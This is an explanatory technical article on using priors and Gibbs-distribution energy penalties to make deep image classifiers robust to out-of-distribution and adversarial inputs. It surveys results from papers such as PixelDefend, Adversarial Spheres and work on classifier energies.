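# Priors and Gibbs-distribution penalties for making deep classifiers robust to unlikely inputs

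## What does it mean to build prior knowledge into a classifier?

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. For example, it might label a photograph "cat" or "ship". Deep classifiers do this with a neural network of many layers, and a training procedure adjusts the network's numerical weights until its answers match the labels on a large set of examples. Such networks are accurate on inputs that resemble the examples. On other inputs, they often assign a high probability to a wrong answer. Small, deliberate changes to an ordinary input can usually cause an error too. Work on robustness tries to reduce both kinds of failure.

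Prior knowledge is anything the designer supplies beyond the labelled examples. *Improving deep learning with prior knowledge and cognitive models* (Mumuni and Mumuni, 2024) lists equations, knowledge graphs, logical rules and probabilities among its forms. Probabilities are the most directly relevant to unlikely inputs. A designer can state in advance which classifiers or inputs are plausible, and can apply that statement during or after training.

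A standard test case is CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes: aeroplane, car, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. Each picture has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so the network receives 3,072 numbers, each between 0 and 1.

### From logits to label probabilities

For a picture x, the last layer of the network outputs ten numbers, the logits, one per class. The softmax function turns them into label probabilities:

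p(y = k | x) = exp(f_k) / [exp(f_1) + … + exp(f_10)]

where f_k is the logit of class k. Each exponential is positive, and dividing by their sum makes the ten results add up to exactly one. If the frog logit is 5 and the other nine are 0, the frog probability is about 0.94. If the frog logit is −15 and the other nine are −20, it is still 0.94, because only the differences between logits affect the result. Even if all ten logits sink together on a strange picture, the probabilities show no trace of it.

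The classifier's ten probabilities sum to one because p(y|x) is the probability of each label given the input x and given that one of the ten labels applies. It doesn't measure how likely x is to appear in the data, so even a photograph of a teapot gets ten probabilities that sum to one. The least committed output is 0.1 for every class, but ordinary training does nothing to push the network towards that output on a teapot, since the training examples include no teapots.

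A network of this kind is a discriminative classifier, which models p(y|x) but not the inputs themselves. The joint probability of a picture and its label is p(x, y) = p(y|x) p(x), so the log-likelihood of the training set is a sum of log p(y|x) terms plus a sum of log p(x) terms. The network's weights appear only in the first sum, so training can ignore the second. Lan and Barner (2019) dispute part of this in *A Probabilistic Representation of Deep Learning*, arguing that the early layers of an ordinary network learn a distribution over inputs as a by-product. But they tested this account on synthetic images of digits, and they grant that training fits the learned distribution to the labelling task, so it may not match the true one.

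*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) measures the resulting overconfidence in a network trained on CIFAR-10, which mislabelled 8.87% of its test pictures. The network's confidence is the largest of the ten probabilities it outputs. It averaged 0.949 on the test pictures, 0.825 on smoothed random noise, and 0.800 on photographs of house numbers, which belong to none of the ten classes.

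Hein and colleagues also proved that, for almost any input to a ReLU network, the network's confidence approaches 1 as the input is scaled up. ReLU units output zero for a negative input and pass a positive one through unchanged. This makes the network piecewise linear, meaning that its input space divides into finitely many regions and the logits are linear functions of the input within each one. As an input is scaled up, it eventually enters one region and stays there. From then on, the gap between the largest logit and the rest keeps growing, which pushes the confidence toward 1.

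However, the theorem needs unbounded inputs, and pixel values stop at 1. *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (2021) adds that magnified inputs are a misleading model of unfamiliar data in high dimensions, where it is unclear whether a brightened digit should count as unfamiliar. These are fair limits on the theorem, but the house-number figures were measured on valid images and do not depend on it. Not every classifier behaves this way. Hein and colleagues proved that radial basis function networks, whose scores depend on distance from stored training points, approach equal probabilities for all classes far from the data.

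### Generative classifiers

A generative classifier works in the opposite direction. It models p(x|y), how likely each class is to produce the input, and obtains label probabilities by Bayes' rule:

p(y|x) = p(x|y) p(y) / p(x)

p(y) is the frequency of class y, which designers can estimate from the training set, and p(x) is the sum of p(x|y) p(y) over all ten classes.

*Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (Li, Kumar and Pathak, 2025) traces generative classification back at least to Fisher's discriminant analysis of 1936. *Generative or Discriminative?* (2025) summarises the classic trade-off: generative models learn faster from few examples, while discriminative models reach a lower error when examples are plentiful. For decades, nobody could model p(x|y) well for data as complicated as photographs. Diffusion models, which are networks trained to remove noise from images, have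 changed that. To classify a picture, Li and colleagues add random noise to it, have the diffusion model predict that noise once under each class label, and choose the label with the smallest error. They attribute the method's good results on shifted data to the training objective, which forces the model to account for the whole picture and not just the few features that happen to predict the label.

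Bayes' rule does not prevent overconfidence by itself. Suppose the ten classes are equally common, that p(x|frog) is 10⁻⁴⁰ for some odd picture, and that p(x|y) is 10⁻⁴⁴ for the other nine. The frog probability comes out at 0.999, although no class was likely to produce the picture. Dividing by p(x) hides how unlikely the picture was, but a generative classifier lets a designer inspect p(x) before trusting the label. *Generative Robust Classification* (2022) makes a similar point about p(x|y), which can help detect unfamiliar inputs.

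### Unfamiliar inputs and attacked inputs

The data distribution is the probability distribution from which the training inputs and ordinary test inputs come. Only a finite sample from it is ever available, as Pham (2026) points out in *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models*. An out-of-distribution input comes from another source, as a house number does for the CIFAR-10 network. An obvious safeguard is to reject any input whose highest label probability is low. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016) proposed this as a baseline but warned that softmax probability alone is a misleading measure of confidence. For the network of Hein and colleagues, a threshold that accepted 95% of the CIFAR-10 test pictures also accepted 78.3% of the house numbers.

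An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually slightly, to make a classifier get it wrong. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They searched for the smallest change that would make a network assign a chosen wrong label to a picture it had classified correctly, and they found one that was hard to see for every sample they tried. The direction of the change matters far more than its size. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made handwritten digits barely legible, yet 51% still received the right label. Adversarial changes about a sixteenth as large reduced accuracy to zero.

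*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) attributes this to the number of inputs. If each of n pixel values moves by ε in the direction that increases a weighted sum, the sum grows by ε times n times the average size of a weight, so thousands of invisible changes add up to a large one. The paper's fast gradient sign method uses this effect. It computes how the loss, which measures how wrong the label probabilities are, changes with each pixel value, then moves every value by ε in the direction that raises the loss.

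Researchers usually fix a limit on the change, so that a picture of a frog stays a picture of a frog. They have two common ways to set it:

- The L-infinity ball of radius ε around a picture contains every picture in which no single value differs by more than ε. A frequent choice for CIFAR-10 is 8/255, or eight steps on the scale of 256 brightness levels in an ordinary image file.
- The L2 ball limits the Euclidean length of the change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

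These limits permit different attacks. Changing all 3,072 values by 8/255 gives a Euclidean distance of about 1.74. An L2 ball of that radius also contains images in which three values change from 0 to 1 and the rest stay the same. Within either limit, an attack may be targeted, aiming for one particular wrong label, or untargeted, aiming for any wrong label.

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a classifier still labels correctly under the strongest attack tried within a stated limit. The figure is provisional, because a better attack can only lower it. According to *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026), many researchers run AutoAttack, an ensemble of four attacks with fixed settings, and an influential checklist also recommends adaptive attacks, which are designed with full knowledge of the defence.

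*Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* (2025) shows that an adaptive attack can lower a detector's performance more than a standard attack does. The defence shifts an image at random before scoring it for defects. The adaptive attack averages its gradients over ten such shifts and differentiates through every component of the defence. On one benchmark, the detector's AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random defective image above a random sound one, was 97.7% on clean images, 76.2% under the standard attack and 67.1% under the adaptive one. On a second benchmark, the two attacks were about equally effective.

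Adversarial training trains a classifier on attacked pictures. For each training picture, an inner step searches for the perturbation within a set limit that raises the loss most, and an outer step then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed picture. An early version by Goodfellow and colleagues cut the error rate on attacked handwritten digits from 89.4% to 17.9%. Later versions mostly use projected gradient descent for the inner search, which takes many small gradient steps and brings the result back within the limit after each one. Using a variant of adversarial training, Jagatap, Joshi and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarially Robust Learning via Entropic Regularization*, reached 57.23% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under a projected gradient descent attack at 8/255. Li and colleagues note that earlier work found that adversarial robustness did not carry over to robustness under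 ordinary shifts in the data.

### What a prior can be about

A prior is a probability distribution that states what someone assumes before seeing the data. Fortuin (2021), in *Priors in Bayesian Deep Learning*, sets out the standard use. The prior p(θ) over a model's parameters θ combines with the likelihood p(D|θ), the probability of the data D under those parameters, to give the posterior:

p(θ|D) = p(D|θ) p(θ) / p(D)

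A neural network's parameters are its weights, and the most common prior over them is a Gaussian centred on zero, which treats small weights as more plausible than large ones. Its logarithm is, up to a constant, a negative multiple of the sum of the squared weights, so searching for the most probable weights is the same as ordinary training with a penalty on large weights. Fortuin doubts that this prior expresses anything people believe. In high dimensions it forces the weights towards a thin spherical shell, which in most cases reflects no useful knowledge.

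People tend to have better intuitions about what a network should do than about what its weights should be, and this is the argument for priors over functions. *All You Need is a Good Functional Prior for Bayesian Deep Learning* (2020) defines the function prior as the distribution of functions computed by networks whose weights are drawn at random from the weight prior. A designer can choose the function prior first and then tune the weight prior to match it. In *Function-Space Regularization for Deep Bayesian Classification*, Lin, Watson and colleagues (2023) put their prior directly on the network's predictions because they consider weight priors hard to interpret and tied to one model. For the CIFAR-10 network, a function prior could express the assumption that every class should get a probability near 0.1 on pictures far from the training set.

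A prior over inputs, p(x), specifies which pictures to expect but nothing about their labels. The word "prior" is a little loose here, since designers nearly always learn p(x) from the training pictures. It is prior only in the sense that it is fixed before the classifier receives a given test picture.

### The Gibbs distribution

The usual way to write a prior over inputs is as a Gibbs distribution, also known as a Boltzmann distribution:

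p(x) = exp(−E(x)/T) / Z

The energy E(x) is low for inputs that are likely under the model and high for unlikely ones. The temperature T sets how sharply probability falls as energy rises. The normaliser Z, or partition function, is the sum of exp(−E(x)/T) over all possible inputs (an integral if inputs are continuous), and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. A Gaussian, or bell curve, has the same form, with T = 1 and an energy equal to half the square of the distance from the mean, measured in standard deviations.

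Suppose that only three pictures exist, with energies 1, 2 and 6.

| Picture | Energy | exp(−E/T) at T = 1 | Probability at T = 1 | exp(−E/T) at T = 4 | Probability at T = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frog in plain view | 1 | 0.368 | 0.73 | 0.779 | 0.48 |
| Frog half hidden by leaves | 2 | 0.135 | 0.27 | 0.607 | 0.38 |
| House number | 6 | 0.002 | 0.005 | 0.223 | 0.14 |
| Sum (Z) | | 0.506 | | 1.608 | |

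The plain frog is 148 times as likely as the house number at T = 1, but only 3.5 times as likely at T = 4. As T approaches zero, the picture with the lowest energy gets nearly all the probability, and at very high temperatures each picture gets about a third. *Minimal-Dissipation Learning for Energy-Based Models* (2025) writes β for the inverse temperature, and *Self-Adapting Noise-Contrastive Estimation for Energy-Based Models* (2022) notes that people often drop T, since the energy function can absorb it.

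With three pictures, Z is a short sum. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values with 256 levels each, so there are about 10⁷³⁹⁸ possible pictures, far too many terms to add up. This matters less for a penalty, because the negative logarithm of p(x) is E(x)/T + log Z, and log Z is the same for every picture. Comparing energies is therefore enough to tell which of two pictures is less likely. Training the energy function is harder because, as Pham explains, Z changes whenever the function's parameters change, so the fit to the data can't be calculated directly. The advantage of this approach is that almost any neural network can serve as an energy function, since its outputs don't have to add up to a fixed total.

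A Gibbs penalty on unlikely inputs always refers to a distribution over inputs, p(x), and from here on "Gibbs distribution" means that one unless labeled otherwise. The literature also uses the term for distributions over other things. The softmax output is a Gibbs distribution over labels, with the negative logit as the energy and a Z of just ten terms. In Bayesian work the distribution is over parameters. Fortuin discusses posteriors raised to the power 1/T, which have the Gibbs form with the negative log posterior as the energy. Jagatap and colleagues use a Gibbs distribution over perturbed copies of a training picture, as does *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir, 2026). In that distribution, probability rises with the classifier's loss and falls with distance from the original, so the likely inputs are small changes that cause high loss, which is nearly the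 reverse of a model of ordinary data.

### Two routes

Hein and colleagues saw two ways to deal with overconfidence far from the training data: change how the classifier is trained, or add a generative model of the inputs.

The training-time approach uses prior knowledge to restrict or influence which classifier is learned. For the CIFAR-10 network, this could mean a prior that favours small weights, a preference for functions that don't favour any class on noise, or adversarial training, which *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (2019) describes as a prior on the features a model can learn. Joint energy-based models go further by training one network to model labels and inputs together. After training, the weights contain the prior knowledge, usually with no separate component to run. The effect can vary between kinds of input. Hein and colleagues trained a second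 CIFAR-10 network to give all classes equal probabilities on noise, including the worst nearby noise a search could find. Average confidence fell from 0.825 to 0.100 on noise and from 0.800 to 0.263 on house numbers, but stayed at 0.764 on CIFAR-100, which contains photographs of different object classes.

The post-training route leaves the trained classifier as it is and adds a second model that supplies E(x). The penalty grows with the energy, as the joint probability of picture and label makes plain:

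log p(x, y) = log p(y|x) − E(x)/T − log Z

The last two terms are the same for all ten labels, so for a fixed picture the penalty cannot change which label ranks first. It can lower the label's confidence or trigger a rejection when the energy passes a threshold. *Are Generative Classifiers More Robust to Adversarial Attacks?* (2018) describes an early scheme that rejects inputs with low likelihood under a generative model. In purification, the penalty guides a search for a similar picture with lower energy, which the classifier then labels instead of the original. The CIFAR-10 network might label a picture of a house number "truck" with a probability of 0.8, but a good energy function would still flag the picture. An attacked picture of a frog is a harder case, because the penalty helps only if the attack has made the picture measurably less likely under the data distribution.

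## Are adversarial inputs unlikely under the data distribution?

An attacker who alters a picture of a frog has to change the classifier's label while keeping the picture close to the original. Neither requirement concerns likelihood, so the attacked picture could be less likely than the original, as a Gibbs penalty requires, about as likely, or more likely. Researchers have reported all three, and much of the disagreement comes from differences in what they measured. Nobody knows the true p(x) of photographs, so each group either made artificial data with a known density or relied on a model's estimate.

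### Attacks that leave the data

The usual argument that adversarial inputs are unlikely is geometric. Photographs occupy a tiny part of pixel space, and researchers often picture that part as a manifold, a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell's *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (2018) emphasizes the codimension, which is the number of dimensions of the space minus that of the surface. If the CIFAR-10 pictures formed a 50-dimensional surface in their 3,072-dimensional pixel space, 3,022 independent directions would lead off it. All the training pictures lie on the surface, so a network can separate the classes well there and still mislabel points just beside it. An attack that searches in every direction is then likely to find an error off the surface, where ordinary pictures don't occur.

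The 2017 paper *PixelDefend*, by Yang Song and colleagues, tested whether adversarial inputs are unlikely on CIFAR-10 using a PixelCNN, a generative network that predicts each pixel value from the values before it. Multiplying the predicted probabilities gives an explicit p(x) for the whole picture. They plotted histograms of likelihood for clean test pictures and for pictures altered by several standard attacks. The attacked pictures were less likely as a group, even though a person could hardly see the changes.

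They turned this into a statistical test. For a new picture, count how many of the N training pictures are no more likely than it is, and call the count T. The p-value is then

p = (T + 1) / (N + 1)

With 50,000 training pictures, a picture whose PixelCNN likelihood is higher than that of only 499 of them gets a p-value of 0.01. Ordinary pictures should take every rank about equally often, so their p-values should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. The p-values of attacked pictures were skewed towards zero for every attack and classifier that Song and colleagues used. Rejecting every picture with a p-value below 0.05 would also reject about 5% of ordinary pictures. A more serious limitation is that these attacks targeted only the classifier and did not try to keep the PixelCNN likelihood high.

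A PixelCNN only estimates p(x), so Gal and Smith (2018), in *Sufficient Conditions for Idealised Models to Have No Adversarial Examples*, built a dataset whose density they could calculate. They first trained a variational autoencoder on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The autoencoder has one network that compresses each image to a code of two numbers and another that decodes it back into an image. They placed a small Gaussian on the code of each 0, 1 and 4, and summed the Gaussians to get an exact density over codes. They then drew 5,000 codes from this density and decoded them to make a training set.

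In both targeted and untargeted attacks on an ordinary network trained on these images, the true density fell on average as the attack went on, and it was already low while the images still resembled the originals. This is good evidence for the geometric account, but the case is extreme because the images form a two-dimensional surface in a space of 784 pixel values. Almost any change to the pixels, including random noise, moves an image off that surface.

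### When a classifier has no adversarial examples

Gal and Smith also proved that a classifier with certain ideal properties cannot have adversarial examples. They define an adversarial example as either an input far from the training data that gets a confident prediction, or a small change to a confidently labelled input that makes the classifier confidently predict another class, so low-confidence errors don't count.

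Their main case is a Bayesian neural network, which keeps a posterior distribution over its weights and averages the predictions of networks drawn from it. The networks agree on the training data, because they all fit it, but may disagree elsewhere. Gal and Smith measure the disagreement by the mutual information between the weights and the label:

I = H(average prediction) − average of H(each network's prediction)

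H is entropy, which for two classes runs from 0 for a certain prediction to 0.69 for an even split. If half the networks are certain of "frog" and half are certain of "truck", the average prediction is an even split and I is 0.69. If every network gives an even split because the picture is ambiguous, I is 0. I is the network's epistemic uncertainty, meaning uncertainty from a lack of data.

The proof, for two classes, goes as follows:

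1. Choose a threshold ε, such as 0.1. A prediction is confident if the probability of class 1 is above 0.9 or below 0.1.
2. Assume that every network in the average labels each training input correctly with probability exactly 1. Assume the same for every transformed copy that the data distribution treats as equivalent, such as a shifted picture.
3. The output changes continuously with the input. Each of these inputs therefore has a small ball around it in which the prediction stays confident and keeps the same label.
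4. Assume that outside all the balls the epistemic uncertainty exceeds H(ε), which is about 0.33 for ε = 0.1.
5. The entropy of the average prediction is never smaller than the epistemic uncertainty. Outside the balls, the output must therefore lie between 0.1 and 0.9.

Every input is now either in a ball, where it gets the right label, or outside, where it gets no confident label.

The proof depends most on step 4, which assumes that confidence drops wherever the proof needs it to. Gal and Smith acknowledge that they haven't shown such a network to exist, and that some Bayesian models raise their uncertainty too slowly or not at all. Step 2 keeps the result from being trivial. A model that rejected everything except exact copies of its training inputs would also have no adversarial examples, but it would be useless. With enough transformations, the balls cover everything the data distribution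 is likely to produce, but those transformations are very hard to specify for photographs.

To see how close a real network could come to an idealised one, Gal and Smith sampled weights by Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow method that approximates the posterior closely. The network's uncertainty was high where the known density of their synthetic digits was low. They then ran a strong iterative attack that could change each pixel value by up to 0.1. The attack changed 52% of an ordinary network's labels, while random noise of the same size changed 3%. Against the Bayesian network, the attack did little better than noise, changing 14% of labels compared with 10%. Raising the limit to 0.2 increased the attack's success rate against the Bayesian network to 32%.

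Averaging several networks is not enough to get this effect. Goodfellow and colleagues trained twelve networks on MNIST from different random starts, and a one-step attack on the whole ensemble with a perturbation limit of 0.25 still produced a 91.1% error rate. A radial basis function network came closer in their tests. It got 55.4% of attacked digits wrong, but its average confidence on those mistakes was 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on clean digits. Gal and Smith list such networks among the models that could meet their conditions, but Goodfellow and colleagues say these networks generalise poorly.

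### Errors among likely inputs

Goodfellow and colleagues tested whether a model trained on the inputs themselves, and not only on labels, would resist attack. They used a multi-prediction deep Boltzmann machine (MP-DBM), a generative model that can also label digits. They chose it because its own inference procedure produces the labels and is differentiable, so any errors would come from the generative model and not from a separate classifier on top. It mislabelled 0.88% of clean MNIST digits and 97.5% of attacked ones at a perturbation limit of 0.25, so being generative doesn't make a model's labels robust. But the experiment measured labels and not p(x), so it doesn't show whether the attacked digits had become less likely under the model.

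Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) studied data with a known density in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, also known as *Adversarial Spheres*. The data are points on two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3, and all points on the same sphere are equally likely. The task is to tell the spheres apart. They trained a ReLU network on 50 million points and found no errors when they tested it on 20 million new ones.

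The attack takes gradient steps that raise the loss and rescales the point to its original length after each one, so the point stays on its sphere and its correct label doesn't change. It still found errors, and on the inner sphere the nearest one was on average 0.18 from a random point, while the closest pair among 10,000 random points was 1.25 apart. No likelihood penalty could detect these errors, even one based on the true p(x), because the misclassified point has exactly the same energy as the original.

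Gilmer and colleagues also proved a limit for any classifier on this dataset. If it labels a share p of the inner sphere correctly, with p at least one half, the average distance from a random point to the nearest error is at most of the order of

Φ⁻¹(p) / √n

where n is the number of dimensions and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. The reason is that nearly all of a high-dimensional sphere's area lies close to its equator. The way to keep errors as far as possible from other points is to gather them in a cap around one pole, but even a cap with 1% of the area extends almost to the equator. In 500 dimensions the formula gives a distance of about 0.10 for an error rate of 1%, and 0.21 for an error rate of one in a million. The trained networks came close to this limit, so on this dataset only a very large cut in the error rate could make them much more robust.

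A simpler network with quadratic units can, however, classify the spheres without error. Its decision boundary is an ellipsoid, and it classifies every point correctly if each of 500 coefficients lies between about 0.59 and 1. After training on the full 50 million points, it met this condition and had no adversarial examples. After training on one million, it had more than 300 coefficients outside this range, yet it again made no errors on 20 million random test points, because the wrong coefficients averaged out on a typical point.

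Gal and Smith give a similar reply. A network that gave the same answer under every rotation would need only one training point from each sphere to classify every point correctly. They conclude that a model which captures the invariances of its data can have adversarial examples only in low-density regions. The argument is convincing for spheres, where the invariance is obvious.

### Pictures from a generator

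Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, studied data that look more like photographs. They assumed that a generator g turns a latent vector z, made up of d independent standard normal numbers, into a picture. They also assumed that g is smooth, so that a small change in z makes only a small change in the picture. They then distinguished two distances from a picture:

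- In-distribution robustness is the distance to the nearest picture with a different predicted label that g can also produce.
- Unconstrained robustness is the distance to the nearest picture of any kind with a different predicted label.

Suppose that g stretches distances by at most a factor L, and that no class takes up more than half the data. Then, for any classifier, the share of pictures with in-distribution robustness of η or less is at least

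1 − √(π/2) · exp(−η² / 2L²)

For η = 2L this comes to 0.83. After normalisation, a typical picture has a length of about √d. If L = 1 and d = 10,000, then η is 2 and the typical length is about 100, so for at least 83% of pictures, a change of about 2% of that length or less is enough to change the label.

The theorem covers all label changes, including correct ones. Even a perfect classifier's label changes where a frog gradually turns into a cat, and the bound applies to people as much as to networks. Fawzi and colleagues conclude that if small changes can't mislead human vision, photographs do not come from a smooth generator with a high-dimensional latent space. We may therefore learn more from the result about which generators are realistic than about classifiers.

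Their measurements don't depend on that assumption. They trained a generator with 100 latent variables on CIFAR-10 and searched for the nearest label change of each kind. For each kind, the table gives the distance within which a quarter of the pictures had a label change, as a percentage of the average picture's length.

| Classifier | Among pictures the generator can produce | Among all pictures | Ratio |
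|---|---|---|---|
| VGG | 0.48% | 0.023% | 21 |
| Wide ResNet | 0.59% | 0.020% | 30 |
| Wide ResNet with adversarial training | 0.83% | 0.20% | 4 |

The theoretical limit for the same generator was 10%, so all three networks were far less robust than the theorem allows. The nearest label changes lie off the generator's surface. This fits the *PixelDefend* histograms, since an attack that isn't restricted to the surface will find these nearer changes. But there are also label changes on the surface, at a distance of less than 1% of the picture's length. The latent vectors also moved by well under 1% of their length, so the generator would have been nearly as likely to draw the new vector as the old one.

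### The classifier's own energy

An ordinary classifier provides an energy function of its own, with no second model. Its logits f_k give two energies:

E(x, y) = −f_y

E(x) = −log[exp(f_1) + … + exp(f_10)]

The joint energy E(x, y) belongs to a picture and a label together, and the marginal energy E(x) to the picture alone. The usual training loss is the difference between them:

−log p(y|x) = E(x, y) − E(x)

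An untargeted attack increases this difference for the correct label, so its gradient pushes the joint energy up and the marginal energy down. A targeted attack is meant to reduce the difference for a chosen wrong label, so its gradient pushes the marginal energy up instead. An example with invented logits shows how much the results can differ.

| Picture | Frog logit | Truck logit | Each other logit | Output | E(x, frog) | E(x) |
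|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original frog | 5 | 0 | 0 | Frog, 0.94 | −5 | −5.1 |
| Untargeted attack | 3 | 20 | 0 | Truck, 1.00 | −3 | −20.0 |
| Targeted attack | −5 | 2 | −5 | Truck, 0.99 | 5 | −2.0 |
| Attack on the gap between two logits | 4 | 5.1 | 0 | Truck, 0.72 | −4 | −5.4 |

Beadini and Masi (2023), in *Exploring the Connection between Robust and Generative Models*, found the untargeted pattern in real networks. They ran projected gradient descent at 8/255 against an ordinary network on Imagenette, a small set of ImageNet photographs. After 40 steps, the attacked pictures had much lower marginal energy than the clean ones, which means they were more likely under the density the classifier defines. The energies of the two groups barely overlapped, and more steps lowered the energy of the attacked pictures further.

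A Gibbs penalty based on this energy would therefore favour the attacked pictures. Beadini and Masi instead flagged any picture whose energy was unusually low. On CIFAR-10, this rule caught 98.38% of attacked pictures and wrongly flagged 1.62% of clean ones, but it caught only 85.45% of pictures attacked with APGD, a variant of projected gradient descent. Unfamiliar inputs tend to have unusually high energy, so the rule for detecting them is the opposite.

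The direction of the shift depends on the attack, as Mirza, Briglia and colleagues (2024), in *Shedding More Light on Robust Classifiers under the lens of Energy-based Models*, showed. They ran a range of attacks against an ordinary Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 and compared the energies with those of the clean test pictures:

- Untargeted projected gradient descent lowered the marginal energy drastically and reduced accuracy to 0%.
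- The targeted version of APGD raised the marginal energy, so its pictures looked less likely than real ones.
- The Carlini-Wagner attack, which works on the gap between logits, left the marginal energies completely overlapping with the natural ones. So did the Square attack.

No threshold on E(x), high or low, would separate the last group from clean pictures.

Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Classifier Can Do More*, seem to contradict this. They state that adversarial changes almost surely move a picture into a low-density, high-energy region, and they base a training method on that premise. As evidence, they plot energies on CIFAR-10 and report an average gap between clean and attacked pictures of 10.18 for an ordinary classifier and 1.46 after standard adversarial training. But their plots show the joint energy E(x, y). Mirza and colleagues also found that projected gradient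 descent raises this energy, so the measurements agree on this point. *Towards Understanding the Generative Capability of Adversarially Robust Classifiers* (2021) likewise describes adversarial training as finding nearby examples with high joint energy and then lowering that energy.

A high joint energy for "frog" means that the combination of this picture and this label is unlikely, but it does not imply that the picture itself is unlikely. For example, the untargeted attack in the table above has a higher joint energy than the original but a far lower marginal energy. A penalty on unlikely inputs has to use the marginal energy, because the correct label of a new picture is unknown.

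### Whose density?

Mirza and colleagues say that attacked pictures are "more likely" only under the model, and they accept earlier evidence that attacks of limited size move pictures off the true data manifold. A picture can be both likely under the model and off the manifold because ordinary training never fits E(x) to the data. Adding 15 to all ten logits would lower E(x) by 15 without changing the loss. An ordinary classifier's marginal energy is therefore a poor guide to the true density, and the finding that attacks lower it is not evidence that attacked pictures are common in the world.

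The only exact results about the true density come from artificial data, and they differ. Attacks lowered the density on Gal and Smith's digits, but on the spheres, errors occurred at full density. Photographs are probably more like the digits than the spheres, since they seem to lie near a structured surface. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, makes this point and concludes that the sphere argument probably doesn't explain practical adversarial examples by itself. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) reviews theorems on both sides. Adversarial examples are inevitable, even for perfect classifiers, if the inputs fill a high-dimensional cube and no class has too concentrated a density, but they are avoidable if each class is concentrated in a small enough region.

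A separate generative model is the most useful of the three sources for a penalty. It makes mistakes even on clean images, but its energy doesn't automatically fall when someone attacks the classifier. *PixelDefend* shows the benefit against an attacker who ignores the generative model. An attacker who knows about it can search for inputs that fool the classifier and also have low energy under the generative model.

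Beadini and Masi attacked their own detector this way. They added a multiple of E(x) to the loss that the attack maximises, which cancels the attack's tendency to lower the energy. The energies of attacked and clean pictures then largely overlapped, making the detector useless, and the classifier's accuracy still fell from 84% to zero. Against a separate model, the extra term would keep the energy from rising instead of from falling. Measurements by Fawzi and colleagues suggest how much more the attacker would then have to change the picture. Staying among the pictures that the generator can produce required a change about 30 times as large for the ordinary Wide ResNet, but only about 4 times as large for the adversarially trained one, which already took a much larger change to fool.

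## How do priors over weights and functions constrain what a classifier learns?

The simplest form of the training-time route is maximum a posteriori (MAP) training, which looks for the one set of weights θ that makes the posterior p(θ|D) largest. With a Gaussian prior, it turns into a standard training technique:

1. Taking the negative logarithm turns the product of likelihood and prior into a sum, so the task is now to minimise L(θ) − log p(θ). Here L(θ) is the training loss, the sum of −log p(y|x, θ) over the N training examples.
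2. If each weight has an independent Gaussian prior with mean zero and standard deviation s, then −log p(θ) equals the sum of the squared weights divided by 2s², plus a constant.
3. The gradient of this penalty for each weight is the weight divided by s². A gradient step of size η is therefore θ ← (1 − η/s²) θ − η ∇L(θ).

The factor (1 − η/s²) shrinks every weight slightly at each step, which is why the method is called weight decay. Most training code averages the loss over the N examples, which makes the decay coefficient 1/(Ns²), or 0.002 for 50,000 pictures and s = 0.1. Decay is therefore stronger with a narrower prior and weaker with more data. The equivalence between the prior and weight decay holds for plain gradient descent but not for optimisers such as Adam, which rescale each weight's gradient separately.

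### The Gibbs posterior

MAP training keeps a single set of weights. The Gibbs posterior keeps a whole distribution over them:

p_β(θ|D) = p(θ) exp(−β L(θ)) / Z

The training loss takes the place of the energy, and β is an inverse temperature that sets how much the data count relative to the prior. At β = 0, the distribution is the prior. At β = 1, with the loss defined above, it is the ordinary Bayesian posterior. Doubling β has the same effect as including every training example twice. As β grows without limit, nearly all the probability moves to the weights with the lowest loss.

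Suppose there are only two candidate networks. Network A has a prior probability of 0.9 and a training loss of 5, while network B has a prior probability of 0.1 and a loss of 3. Network A's probability is 0.90 at β = 0, 0.55 at β = 1 and 0.02 at β = 3.

The Gibbs posterior is also the solution to an optimisation problem. For any distribution q over weights,

β · (average loss under q) + KL(q ‖ p) = KL(q ‖ p_β) − log Z

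KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero only when they are identical. Since log Z does not depend on q, the left side is smallest when q is the Gibbs posterior. This distribution is therefore the best trade-off between low training loss and closeness to the prior, with β setting their relative weight. *A unifying Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua, 2025) proves this for β = 1 with a loss averaged over possible attacks.

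### Why small weights are not enough

It is tempting to think that small weights make a classifier robust, since they make its scores change more slowly. A linear classifier shows why this fails. Let the score of a picture x be w·x + b, with "frog" as the label if the score is positive and "truck" if it is negative. By the argument of Goodfellow and colleagues, an attacker who can change each pixel value by up to ε can lower the score by

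ε (|w_1| + … + |w_n|) = ε ‖w‖₁

where ‖w‖₁ is the L1 norm of the weights. The smallest ε that can flip a frog's label is the point at which this drop equals the original score:

ε* = (w·x + b) / ‖w‖₁

Halving b and all the weights halves the top and bottom of this fraction, so ε* stays the same. For example, if the 3,072 weights have an average size of 0.01, a perturbation of 8/255 shifts the score by 0.96. A frog image with a score of 0.8 drops to −0.16 and is classified as a truck. With b and the weights halved, the score drops from 0.4 to −0.08, and the image is still classified as a truck. Halving them only lowers the classifier's confidence, reducing the probability of "frog" for the original image from 0.69 to 0.60. The same is true of a deep ReLU network without bias terms, because multiplying all its weights by a constant rescales all its logits by the same factor.

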